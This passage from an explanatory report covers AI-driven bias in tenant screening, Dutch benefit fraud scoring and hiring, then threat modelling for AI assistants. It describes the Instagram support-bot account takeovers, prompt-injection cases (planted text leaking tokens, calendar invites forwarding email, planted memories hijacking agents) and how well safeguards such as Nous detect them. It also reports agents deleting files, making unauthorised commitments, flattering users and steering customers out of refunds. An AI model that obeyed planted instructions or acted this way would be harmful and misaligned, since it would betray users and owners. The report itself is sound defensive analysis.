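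Louis was as identifiable as any victim of fraud, and she lost a home. The score also came close to being an action. Landlords could not adjust it, and in July 2023 the judge ruled that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that property owners relied on it alone. If they did, the score led to a refusal without human review, just as an unsupervised agent can make a payment without anyone checking it.

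SafeRent settled for $2.275 million without admitting fault, so no court decided whether the score discriminated. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) followed a motion that SafeRent did not oppose. For five years, SafeRent must require landlords who request a score to certify that the applicant does not hold a publicly funded housing voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Applicants can receive compensation from the settlement, which took two and a half years, but not the homes that other people have since moved into.

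### A risk model that stopped payments

In the Netherlands, a biased system helped push families into severe financial trouble. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the tax authorities adopted in 2013 to find inaccurate or fraudulent claims for childcare benefits. The model used nationality as one factor in each applicant's risk score. It included a self-learning algorithm, which changed how the model worked without anyone programming the changes.

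When the model selected a family, the authorities immediately suspended its payments. A civil servant then investigated but could not see what information had produced the score. Officials asked parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the money, and often refused to tell them what was missing. The authorities also had to show that their new methods paid for themselves, which gave them a reason to recover as much money as possible, whether or not an accusation was accurate.

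NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports the results of a later analysis by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which covered all applications from 2014 and 2018. In 2014, people of foreign descent were eight times as likely as people of Dutch descent to face further checks based on the model. They were also seven times as likely to be labelled as intentionally or grossly negligent, after which the authorities usually demanded the whole benefit back, even from parents who could not afford it. The difference was smaller across all forms of supervision, which people of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face.

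These demands were heaviest for poor families because the state reimbursed up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income households but 33.3% for high-income ones. On costs of €10,000, a poor family could therefore owe €9,600, while a rich family would owe about €3,300.

The damage was also hard to undo. In January 2021 the government announced a fixed sum for each victim, which Amnesty criticised for ignoring individual circumstances. BTW Media cautions that official progress reports do not prove that every affected family has received full redress.

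Amnesty blames the affair only partly on the model. It also blames harsh rules, unjustified accusations and officials who failed to act on warnings, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 found fault with all three branches of the state. But leaks usually have several causes too, and few people would call a theft less serious for that reason. EchoLeak, for example, worked only because a series of safeguards failed.

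The affair also suggests that a flaw can harm many people without an adversary. The tax authorities routinely ran their model on applications and renewals, so any bias in it recurred without anyone having to find it and exploit it repeatedly, as a thief would.

For years, each family knew that its own payments had stopped, but not that families like it came under suspicion more often. The institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, called the 2022 analysis the first detailed answer to whether this was happening. Because of the analysis, parents no longer had to prove discrimination, and the tax authorities instead had to show in each case that they had not discriminated. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm* similarly warns product designers that bias often can't be seen in individual outputs and may emerge only across many users.

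The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still use AI to look for benefit fraud, and that their tools appear to flag certain groups disproportionately. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

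### A hundred rejections

Bias is even harder to see in hiring, because most applicants are rejected anyway. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so may reproduce old biases, which Workday disputes.

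According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. That is about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications, so a single rejection is almost no evidence of bias. A hundred rejections in a row are stronger evidence, because only about one applicant in 2,700 would have that record if each application had an independent 7.6% chance of an offer. But chances vary a great deal between people and jobs, and someone who applied only for unusually competitive posts could be rejected 100 times without any bias.

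The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the case continue on a theory of "disparate impact", which covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately affect a protected group. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for that step a "low bar", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says courts look more closely once the parties have exchanged evidence.

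Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*). In June 2026 she let most of the disputed parts of a revised complaint stand, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The surviving parts included claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

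More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Judge Lin to break up the group that had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

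Workday's main defence is that employers' own staff, not its software, decide whom to reject. More than 11,500 organisations use the software, and each chooses whether to switch on the disputed features. These compare a CV with a job posting, measure how well an application matches, or find past applicants for recruiters. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

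Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rejected applicant would have the same experience with either kind of employer, whatever the tool did. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants progressed at each kind of employer. But the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

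If the plaintiffs are right, many people lost work but cannot prove that they were among those harmed. For example, if a biased tool lowered the chance of getting a job by one percentage point for each of 10,000 older applicants, about 100 of them would lose a job they would otherwise have got, but nobody could say which 100. Those people would be no better off than identifiable victims, and they would be less able to complain.

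### When bias, leaks and fraud coincide

Sometimes one reply is both biased and manipulative. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested exploited customers more when they mentioned distress or being short of money. An assistant that does this treats one group systematically worse than another, so it is biased by the definition used here. The same loss also does more harm to people with little money to spare.

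Assistants can also protect some groups less well than others. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* uses the term "capability fairness" for a model that performs equally well for different groups, or differs only for a good reason. An assistant that recognised a scam message in English but missed the same message in Tagalog would fail this standard, and a Tagalog speaker could lose their savings. Scammers' use of AI for translation probably makes such gaps more harmful.

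The most disadvantaged people don't always suffer most, though. The assistants that Jiang and colleagues tested did not exploit customers who knew little about the subject any more than they exploited better-informed customers.

Privacy and discrimination also overlapped in the Dutch case. The country's privacy regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over the childcare benefits affair and said that treating dual nationality as a risk was both illegal and discriminatory. It later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 people suspected of fraud (DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)).

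The Dutch model was meant to prevent fraud. A government or bank that always treats fraud as worse than bias may accept a tool that catches a few more fraudsters by wrongly accusing people from one group. Developers make a similar choice when they decide how readily an assistant should refuse a request or flag an account.

### What existing rankings measure

Li and colleagues point out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends prioritising AI risks by projected impact. Their count of reported incidents measures only part of that impact. It includes many financial losses, but only one lost opportunity and one loss of benefits.

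This could mean that generative AI rarely causes allocative harm, or that such harm goes unreported because a tool that slightly lowers a group's chances produces no single event for a journalist to cover. The study also leaves out other kinds of AI, such as the scoring tools in the Dutch and American cases. Most of the harm in its incidents fell on people who had not used the system at fault, a description that fits both rejected tenants and people who receive scammers' messages.

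Microsoft's guidance for designers covers six kinds of harm, including inaccurate and biased output. The harshest penalty is for overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answers without checking them. A product that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails Microsoft's review, whatever its overall score. The guidance ranks harms that designers can fix and has no separate category for fraud or data leaks, presumably because other teams handle security.

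According to Li and colleagues, some classifications also record how severe a harm is, how widely it spreads and whether it is reversible. These measures can rank harms differently. Suppose one retiree loses $100,000 in savings to a scam, while a biased tool costs 100 unidentified applicants jobs that would each have paid them $10,000 more a year. After a year, the total loss from bias is ten times as large, but the retiree has lost more than any single applicant. Better data would not settle which harm is worse, because people can disagree about whether to add up losses, which puts the biased tool first, or give priority to the worst-off person, which may put the scam first.

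### A narrower claim

Manipulation, leaks and fraud usually harm an individual more than biased depiction does. Losing one's savings, or having an employer learn of one's illness, is worse than reading another story in which the nurse is a woman. This comparison is weaker evidence about the total effect on a group, because a stereotype that a model repeats to hundreds of millions of people could do a great deal of damage even if none of them had a loss to report.

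These harms are not more consequential than every case of biased output. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents lost money because of decisions they could not understand or easily contest, and they waited years for redress. Many victims of fraud lose less, and someone who stops a card payment in time may lose nothing.

A better predictor of harm is whether the output leads directly to an action that the person affected can't check, contest or reverse. By this standard, a risk score that stops a family's income is comparable to an agent that pays a scammer. A scam message is less dangerous than either because the recipient can still ignore it. A model's rating of a CV matters little to a student practising for interviews, but it matters a great deal if a company automatically rejects everyone with a low rating. The Workday case depends largely on how close employers came to doing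 that.

Whether there is an adversary still affects how a developer looks for problems. A developer can detect bias by comparing how a system treats many ordinary applicants, but that sample won't show what a thief could make an assistant do.

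## How does threat modelling find these harms before release?

In threat modelling, the people who build or deploy an assistant work out who could misuse it, how they would do it and what the victims would lose. They can start from a sketch of the system's design, long before there are any conversations to sample.

### Four questions

Engineers at Microsoft did much of the early work on threat modelling, from about 1999. One of them, Adam Shostack, developed a set of four questions between 2006 and 2014 that many security teams now use. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains how a team uses them:

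1. "What are we working on?" The team agrees on a simple picture of the system.
2. "What can go wrong?" It looks for problems before they happen.
3. What will it do about each problem?
4. Did it do the job well?

He chose the wording carefully. "Working on" focuses a team on the part it is changing now, where corrections are still easy. "What can go wrong?" lets a manager answer without first learning what engineers mean by a threat. The third question is broader than how to fix the problem, because a team may also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or drop the feature.

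The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement by practitioners, asks instead whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack thinks this wording suits organisations that are just starting, but points out that "good enough" is hard to define. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies the questions to generative AI and requires its own teams to supply a threat model before a security review can begin.

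Teams usually answer the first question with a diagram of how data moves through the system. According to teaching notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, they should identify the users, the active components, the data, the flows between them and the trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. To answer the second question, teams write abuse cases, short descriptions of how someone could misuse the system. They then rank these cases and assign each one a control, a measure that prevents or limits the harm.

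### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could carry out some requests itself, such as resetting a password. It also began offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. Many users had reason to want this because recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

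Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how attackers were able to recover accounts that weren't theirs. A locked-out user could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any email address that didn't belong to the account, but it sent the link anyway. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in, unless the account had two-factor authentication turned on, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

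An intruder could then read the account's private messages and see the holder's contact details and date of birth. Meta said it didn't know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April. The flaw may have been known earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. Meta discovered it on 31 May. Krebs on Security reports that instructions spread on Telegram that weekend, and that hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

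Meta disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links it had sent. Some people were still reporting takeovers in early June (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*).

The Maine listing puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Whittaker writes that Meta notified "at least" that many, but the figure may be closer to a maximum. Meta called its Nebraska count of 37 people an upper bound because some people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real account holders. It presumably counted the same way elsewhere.

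### Drawing the flow

A diagram based on Meta's notice would contain four flows, which the table lists in order.

| Step | From | To | What passes | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person asking for help | Assistant | The name of an account and an email address | None, since anyone may ask for help |
| 2 | Assistant | Account recovery system | A request to send that account's reset link to that address | Does this person own the account? |
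| 3 | Recovery system | The email address | The reset link | None, if step 2 was sound |
| 4 | Whoever has the link | Instagram's login page | A new password | A second proof of identity, if the holder has turned it on |

The most important trust boundary is at step 2, where what a stranger types can first affect anyone, because a system with power over every account acts on it. The recovery system therefore needed to compare the address with the one on the account, or get some other proof of ownership, before doing anything else.

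The team would next list the assets, or things worth protecting: the account, its messages, any linked services and sometimes the account name itself. The actors include the account holder and a stranger who wants the account. Both say that the account is theirs and that they can't log in. A holder who has also lost access to their old email will ask to use a new address, just as the stranger does, so no filter could reliably tell the two apart by the wording of their requests.

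In the abuse case, a stranger asks the assistant to send another person's reset link to an address the stranger controls, then uses the link to take over the account.

Computer scientists call this kind of failure a "confused deputy", in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for its debugging notes. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that folder named it, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records.

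Instagram's recovery system could likewise send a reset link for any account, though the stranger asking had no right to one. David C uses the term for language models that obey planted text. But Instagram's system, like the support chatbots De Ceukelaire tested, didn't check who was asking.

### "Functioned as intended"

Meta wrote in its notice that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in a separate code path for the missing check. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, focused more on the chatbot, telling Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as easy to persuade and trick. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection and blamed the decision to let a support bot skip the whole recovery process.

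Meta seems to be right on the narrow point that faulty code, rather than the model, allowed the abuse. A model immune to every kind of trickery would still have passed on the request, because legitimate users make the same one. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would have been just as easy to abuse. Meta plans to fix the check on email addresses, and the notice mentions no change to the model.

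The statement is less convincing as a defence of the product. Meta chose to connect the assistant to the recovery system, and the people who lost their accounts had no reason to care which part failed. Meta was also writing to a regulator, so it had a motive to describe the fault as narrowly as possible. Meta didn't explain in the notice why the check was missing. The people who built the assistant may have expected the recovery system to verify the address, while those responsible for the recovery system expected requests to arrive already verified.

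Testing the model alone would probably not have revealed the problem. A tester who asked for a reset link would have received a polite, relevant reply and might have recorded a success. The tester would have found the failure only by checking which inbox received the link.

Shostack describes a similar division of work in mobile software, where separate teams often build an app and the servers behind it. Each team is best able to deal with threats to its own part, and ideally they also work together to find threats to the whole system. But he warns that some security specialists worry so much about threats arising from combinations of parts that they study larger and larger systems, and less and less of their analysis leads to anything a team can act on.

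Modelling the whole of Instagram would run into that difficulty. It is more manageable to pick one dangerous request, such as a password reset, and trace it through every component that handles it, whichever team owns the component. Meta has since begun reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. Before launch, the same work would have needed to cover only one new route into an existing system.

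### Ranking the abuse cases

A support assistant has more than one abuse case, and no team can deal with all of them at once. A common way to prioritise them is to score each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores. The scores below are invented.

| Abuse case | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger has someone else's reset link sent to their own address | 4 | 5 | 20 | The recovery system compares the address with the one on the account |
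| A stranger gets the assistant to reveal an account holder's phone number | 3 | 3 | 9 | The assistant can't read contact details until the person has proved who they are |
| The assistant sends a locked-out user to a scammer's "support" page | 2 | 4 | 8 | Software removes links to outside sites |
| The assistant uses a user's panic about a lost account to sell a paid service | 2 | 3 | 6 | The operator bans sales goals from recovery conversations, and an auditor checks |
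| Someone floods the assistant with requests to run up its costs | 4 | 1 | 4 | The software limits requests |

The ranking depends heavily on guesses. If a team felt sure the recovery system already checked addresses, it would give the first abuse case a likelihood of 1. That case's score would fall from 20 to 5, below the sales pitch, and the team might never test the check. The method can therefore rank a threat too low because of the assumption the team should be questioning. Scoring each case as if its main control had failed would avoid this, though the scores would still be guesses.

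Multiplying the scores is another problem, because they only rank risks. An impact of 5 isn't five times as bad as an impact of 1. Suppose one flaw is certain to cost a company $1,000 a year, while another has a 1% chance each year of costing $10 million. The first might score 5 × 1 and the second 1 × 5, so they would tie, even though the expected annual loss is $1,000 for the first and $100,000 for the second.

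Impact also depends on whose loss is being measured. One stolen account is a small expense for Meta, but it could be a disaster for a shopkeeper who finds all her customers through Instagram. Two careful teams could easily rank the same assistant's risks differently. The ranking still helps a team decide what to look at first, if the team writes down its reasons and doesn't treat a low score as proof of safety.

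### Assigning controls

The obvious defence against the takeovers is to send reset links only to the address already on the account. But this shuts out people who have lost access to that address, who may need the assistant most. Meta could ask them for a photograph of an identity document, but it would then have to protect a large collection of them. Shostack describes a team that rejects such photographs at sign-up for this reason. Meta could also warn the old address and wait a few days before sending the link, so that the real holder can object. This would help less if the holder no longer reads mail at the old address, and it would delay honest users.

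The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends that assistants that can act have only the permissions their task needs, and that a person approve actions with a large effect, such as changing permissions or deleting data. It also recommends that the operator log what the assistant does and limit how often it can use its tools. Approval helps only if the person reads what they approve, which is unlikely with thousands of password resets.

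Several controls can protect users when one fails. On Instagram, two-factor authentication stopped intruders even after they had obtained a reset link. If intruders took over all 20,225 accounts between 17 April and 31 May, they averaged about 460 a day, so an alarm that counted reset links sent to unfamiliar addresses might have gone off early and shortened the incident.

When Meta announced the launch of the support assistant, it also described a related defence, an AI system that had prevented an account takeover in early tests. The system had detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which a human reviewer might have thought harmless on its own. Meta didn't say whether the system was monitoring Instagram accounts when the takeovers began.

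### Checklists for what can go wrong

A team has to think of abuse cases like the Instagram one before release, which is harder than writing them after the fact. A checklist makes the team less likely to overlook a whole type of threat.

STRIDE is the best-known security checklist. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* applies its six categories to AI: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). A team that checked each flow in the Instagram diagram for spoofing would have asked who was requesting the link.

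STRIDE is designed to find violations of a system's rules, so it would not identify the harm in the case of the airline assistant that talked a customer who was short of money out of a refund. That harm came from the operator's own instruction, which the assistant followed, and nobody impersonated anyone or gained unauthorized access.

LINDDUN is the equivalent for privacy. Its seven categories are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Unlike most security checklists, it is useful even when there is no attacker. "Unawareness" covers the ChatGPT users who didn't know that contractors might read their conversations. "Identifying" covers the man whose unusual job identifies him even after a filter removes his name.

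Under STRIDE, it is a threat if someone can deny what they did, so a company should keep logs. Those logs can be a threat under LINDDUN because they can leave a person unable to deny something, as when a court obtains their chats about an illness. An operator needs logs to investigate a theft, but the logs are also private data that can leak. A team that uses both checklists at least has to decide how much to record and how long to keep it.

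MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is most useful once a team has an abuse case and wants to know how attackers have done something similar. It is little help with accidents, such as an assistant mistakenly revealing a tenant's medical appointment to a landlord, because the landlord has used no technique.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of the main risks for developers. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency". The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes excessive agency as giving a system too much ability to use tools or connect to other systems, so that a mistaken or manipulated output does damage. OWASP's separate list for agents, first published in December 2025, also includes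 the exploitation of people's trust in an agent, so it comes closest to covering manipulation.

A threat can appear on a list without anyone having studied it thoroughly. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that tested attacks and published their materials. Most of this testing concerned prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent. Threats that arise between people and agents received less attention. The closer review left out studies that released no materials, so it may have missed some work on manipulation.

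In July 2026, *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) proposed a checklist for the language-model part of a system. The name stands for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as human), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Shostack recommends applying STRIDE to the whole system and adding PHANTOM-B only where there is a model. The Instagram bug would fall under "missing security engineering", which he calls a catch-all, so a team would still need STRIDE or a similar method to find it.

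Shostack also compares PHANTOM-B with its rivals. He rates ATLAS as highly detailed but hard to learn and use, and the OWASP list for language models as easy to learn. He criticises that list for separating sensitive information disclosure from system prompt leakage, since both would be information disclosure under STRIDE. His ratings are one expert's opinion of tools that compete with his own.

The next table shows how far each checklist helps with manipulation, leaks and fraud.

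| Checklist | Best use | Manipulation | Leaks | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Security of a whole system | Leaves it out | Covers them | Covers impersonation and stolen access |
| LINDDUN | Privacy, with or without an attacker | Covers only users' ignorance about their data | Covers them | Leaves most of it out |
| ATLAS | Looking up attackers' techniques | Leaves most of it out | Covers attacks but not accidents | Covers attacks on or through AI systems |
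| OWASP, language-model applications | A quick review by developers | Leaves most of it out | Covers them | Covers false information and excessive agency |
| OWASP, agents | Reviewing tools, memory and permissions | Covers misuse of trust in an agent | Covers them | Covers misuse of tools and identities |
| PHANTOM-B | The language-model part of a system | Covers over-reliance and treating the model as human | Covers prompt injection and what the model can reach | Covers it only indirectly |

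Threat-modelling checklists cover leaks best and manipulation worst, probably because most of their makers work in computer security, where the operator is normally the party to protect. To look for manipulation, a team has to add the operator to its list of possible adversaries, and a company's own staff may be reluctant to do that.

Threat modelling can miss fraud for a different reason. The Poipet scammers were ordinary customers who used ChatGPT to write to people elsewhere, so they crossed no trust boundary inside the product. A diagram of ChatGPT's data flows would omit their victims unless it included an arrow from the user to the people who receive what the user writes.

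### Owner-Harm: starting from the victim

A team can also start by asking who would be harmed. In *Owner-Harm* (April 2026), Zhang and Jiang argue that safety tests for agents mostly concern criminals who use an agent against other people. They focus on agents that harm their "owner", the party that deploys the agent, gives it access and answers for what it does. In the Instagram case, the owner would be Meta.

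They divide such harm into eight categories. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful test scenarios that their own safety system, Nous, detected.

| Category | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Slack's assistant reveals private tokens after reading planted text | 100% |
| Infrastructure exposure | An agent writes cloud settings that leave a database open | 100% |
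| Privacy exposure | A planted calendar invitation makes Copilot forward sensitive emails | 100% |
| Inner circle leak | A client list or merger plan reaches outsiders | 89.3% |
| Asset destruction | A coding agent deletes files that the business needs | 64.3% |
| Exfiltration via tools | Data leaves through a tool the agent is allowed to use | 57.1% |
| Hijacking | A planted memory keeps an agent working for an attacker | 93.3% |
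| Unauthorized autonomy | Air Canada's chatbot commits the airline to refund terms | 70.0% |

These percentages are weak evidence because Zhang wrote the 300 harmful scenarios after tuning Nous and labelled them alone. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge this and call the results diagnostic.

Two tests made by other researchers are more informative. Nous detected all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, which covers crimes such as hacking and harassment, with no false alarms. AgentDojo tests whether planted instructions can make an agent act against the person it serves, for example by sending money to a stranger. Nous stopped only 4 of 27 of these attacks, or 14.8%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.9% to 32.5%.

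The difference seems to arise because much of Nous's success on AgentHarm depended on fixed rules about particular tools and commands, such as those for running code or reading protected files. These rules hardly covered the tools that agents in AgentDojo used to send money, write emails and change calendars. A payment also looks the same whether the user or an attacker asked for it. To tell the two apart, a safeguard needs information about what the user requested and whom the owner trusts.

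Zhang and Jiang then gave the same tests to an ordinary language model, with a short yes-or-no question about whether an action was harmful. It detected 62.7% of the AgentHarm scenarios and 59.3% of the AgentDojo attacks (16 of 27). They conclude that harm to owners isn't inherently harder to recognise. But on AgentDojo the model was given a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's action, which may have made its task much easier. It also wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless AgentHarm scenarios, too many for a business that runs thousands of ordinary tasks a day.

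Telling Nous what the user wanted didn't help. In a trial with 12 AgentDojo tasks, its detection rate was 8.3% (one task), but the sample is too small to show that the extra information made it worse. Zhang and Jiang suspect that a safeguard needs to compare the user's goal with the agent's action step by step, rather than just receive the goal as additional text.

Owner-Harm's eight categories are more useful for threat modelling than its scores. Zhang and Jiang judged that OWASP's list for language models fully covers four of them, partly covers three and leaves out inner circle leaks. A merger plan, for example, contains no password or bank number that a filter could recognise, so the team has to say in advance who counts as an insider. The categories also include mistakes that involve no attacker, such as Air Canada's.

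The Owner-Harm definition has a large gap of its own, because it covers only what makes the owner worse off. If an airline's assistant persuades a customer to give up a refund, the airline gains, so the definition excludes the harm to the customer. It also excludes the harm when a companion app makes its users feel guilty for leaving. A company that used Owner-Harm as its only threat model would protect itself well but could still harm its customers.

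### Letting a model do the search

Checking every data flow against every category is slow. The face-recognition system that Savaliya and colleagues examined had seven flows, so LINDDUN's seven categories alone give 49 combinations to check. Their proposed method, PriMod4AI, uses a language model to do most of the checking.

Someone first converts the diagram into a short record for each flow, listing its source, its destination, and the type and sensitivity of its data. For each flow, the software then picks the seven best-matching passages from a collection of known threats. The collection combines LINDDUN with attacks on trained models, drawn from about 30 publications. LINDDUN alone can miss these attacks because it covers data that moves between components rather than data that a model has learned from. Finally, a language model uses the record and the passages to list the likely threats,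 with a reason for each.

For one data flow in the face-recognition system, the method identified two threats. Someone could intercept the facial data if the system sent it without encryption, which is an ordinary privacy threat. Someone could also attack the AI itself by using the stored measurements to reconstruct a person's features.

Savaliya and colleagues tested PriMod4AI on that system and on a self-driving car with 14 flows, using two open models. They compared its results with those of PILLAR, an older tool that also uses a language model but considers only the LINDDUN categories. After an analyst removed irrelevant combinations of flow and category from PILLAR's list, PriMod4AI found 77.5% to 85.2% of those that remained. No expert had established which threats the two systems faced, so the comparison measures how similar the tools' results are but not how many threats both tools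 missed.

The two models also agreed with each other on 78% of the threats for face recognition and 72% for the car. The paper reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but its values are hard to reconcile with these percentages. Two raters who agree on 78% of a set of yes-or-no judgements can't have a kappa above about 0.58, and the paper gives 0.75. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the models were right, since they may have learned from much of the same text.

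Neither system in the test was an assistant. An assistant's flows are harder to describe in advance, because a single conversation can contain anything from a recipe to a diagnosis, and an agent may choose which tools to use as it works.

PriMod4AI also depends on the diagram it receives. If nobody draws the flow from Instagram's assistant to the recovery system, the software cannot analyse it. Having a model draw the diagram may not solve this. Shostack recalls a student in one of his courses calling a language model's diagram "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter.

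## What does threat modelling miss, and how is it checked?

Even a diagram that marks every trust boundary shows only what its makers consider part of the system. They may leave out the company they work for, unintended harms, and features that don't exist yet.

### When the operator is the threat

If an airline's staff listed their own sales department as an adversary, they would have to write, in a document their managers will read, that its voucher promotion could harm a customer who is short of money.

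A company whose threat model leaves out the ways it could use its assistant to exploit customers won't find them in research on attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 507 kinds of attack on language models by the attacker's goal: harmful output, control of the system's tools, private information or a disrupted service. Exploiting customers fits none of these goals, because an operator doesn't need to attack an assistant that already takes its instructions. A company could ask a consumer group to write the missing abuse cases, but it would have to show the group its system prompt.

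### Harm that nobody plans

A team that asks who would want to misuse an assistant will miss flattery, which can do harm without anyone intending it. Suppose a woman tells her assistant every evening about a colleague she suspects of undermining her. Each reply is sympathetic, and none would fail a review. After six weeks she resigns over a suspicion that a friend would have questioned in the first week. A data-flow diagram shows all those conversations as a single arrow, so it can't show harm that builds up over time.

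In the studies that Baek and colleagues examined, researchers also paid less attention to threats that persist or develop over a long time. Time alone doesn't make an assistant dangerous, since eight weeks of covert political argument hardly influenced the voters in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. But this woman brings up her subject every evening, which is far more often than those voters brought up politics.

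Safeguards that inspect an agent's actions have a similar gap. In one AgentDojo test, a hotel's description contains planted advertising, and the agent passes it on to the user. Zhang and Jiang note that their system had nothing to block, because the agent only wrote text without using a tool.

### People outside and features added later

A team can easily add scam victims to a threat model diagram once somebody thinks of them. It still has to decide how much weight to give their losses, because those losses don't appear in the developer's accounts.

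Features added after the review are harder to handle, because the threat model may have been right when the team wrote it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running commands. A setting called Auto Mode replaces those requests with an automatic check, and *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it became the default in mid-August 2026. A customer whose threat model relied on employees approving each command could have lost that control without changing anything. Teams therefore need to watch for changes and repeat the review when an assistant gains a tool, a memory or a new default.

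### Does threat modelling find the threats?

The evidence is limited, and very little of it concerns AI assistants. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies have examined how organisations use threat modelling in practice.

The most detailed measurement comes from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), in which 57 master's students applied STRIDE to a newspaper publishing system. Two experts worked out which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied, then marked the students' reports. In the first two years of the study, about 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the average team found only 36% of those that applied. Each correct threat took about 33 minutes to find.

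The teams' results also varied widely, from one that found 53 threats and missed two to another that found eight and missed 52. Spending longer didn't reliably help, and the students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Professionals may do better, but the experts checked the teams' threats against STRIDE's catalogue, so a threat outside it, such as a hidden sales goal, didn't count as missed.

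Choosing another method seems to matter less than expected. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two industrial teams. The team using STRIDE listed 27 threats, but 15 lacked enough detail to assess, leaving 12. The other team used a variant designed to produce a shorter list and reported 13. Only one team used each method, so any difference could have come from the people. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which a visual method was better than a textual one at identifying threats, and a repetition that found the two equivalent.

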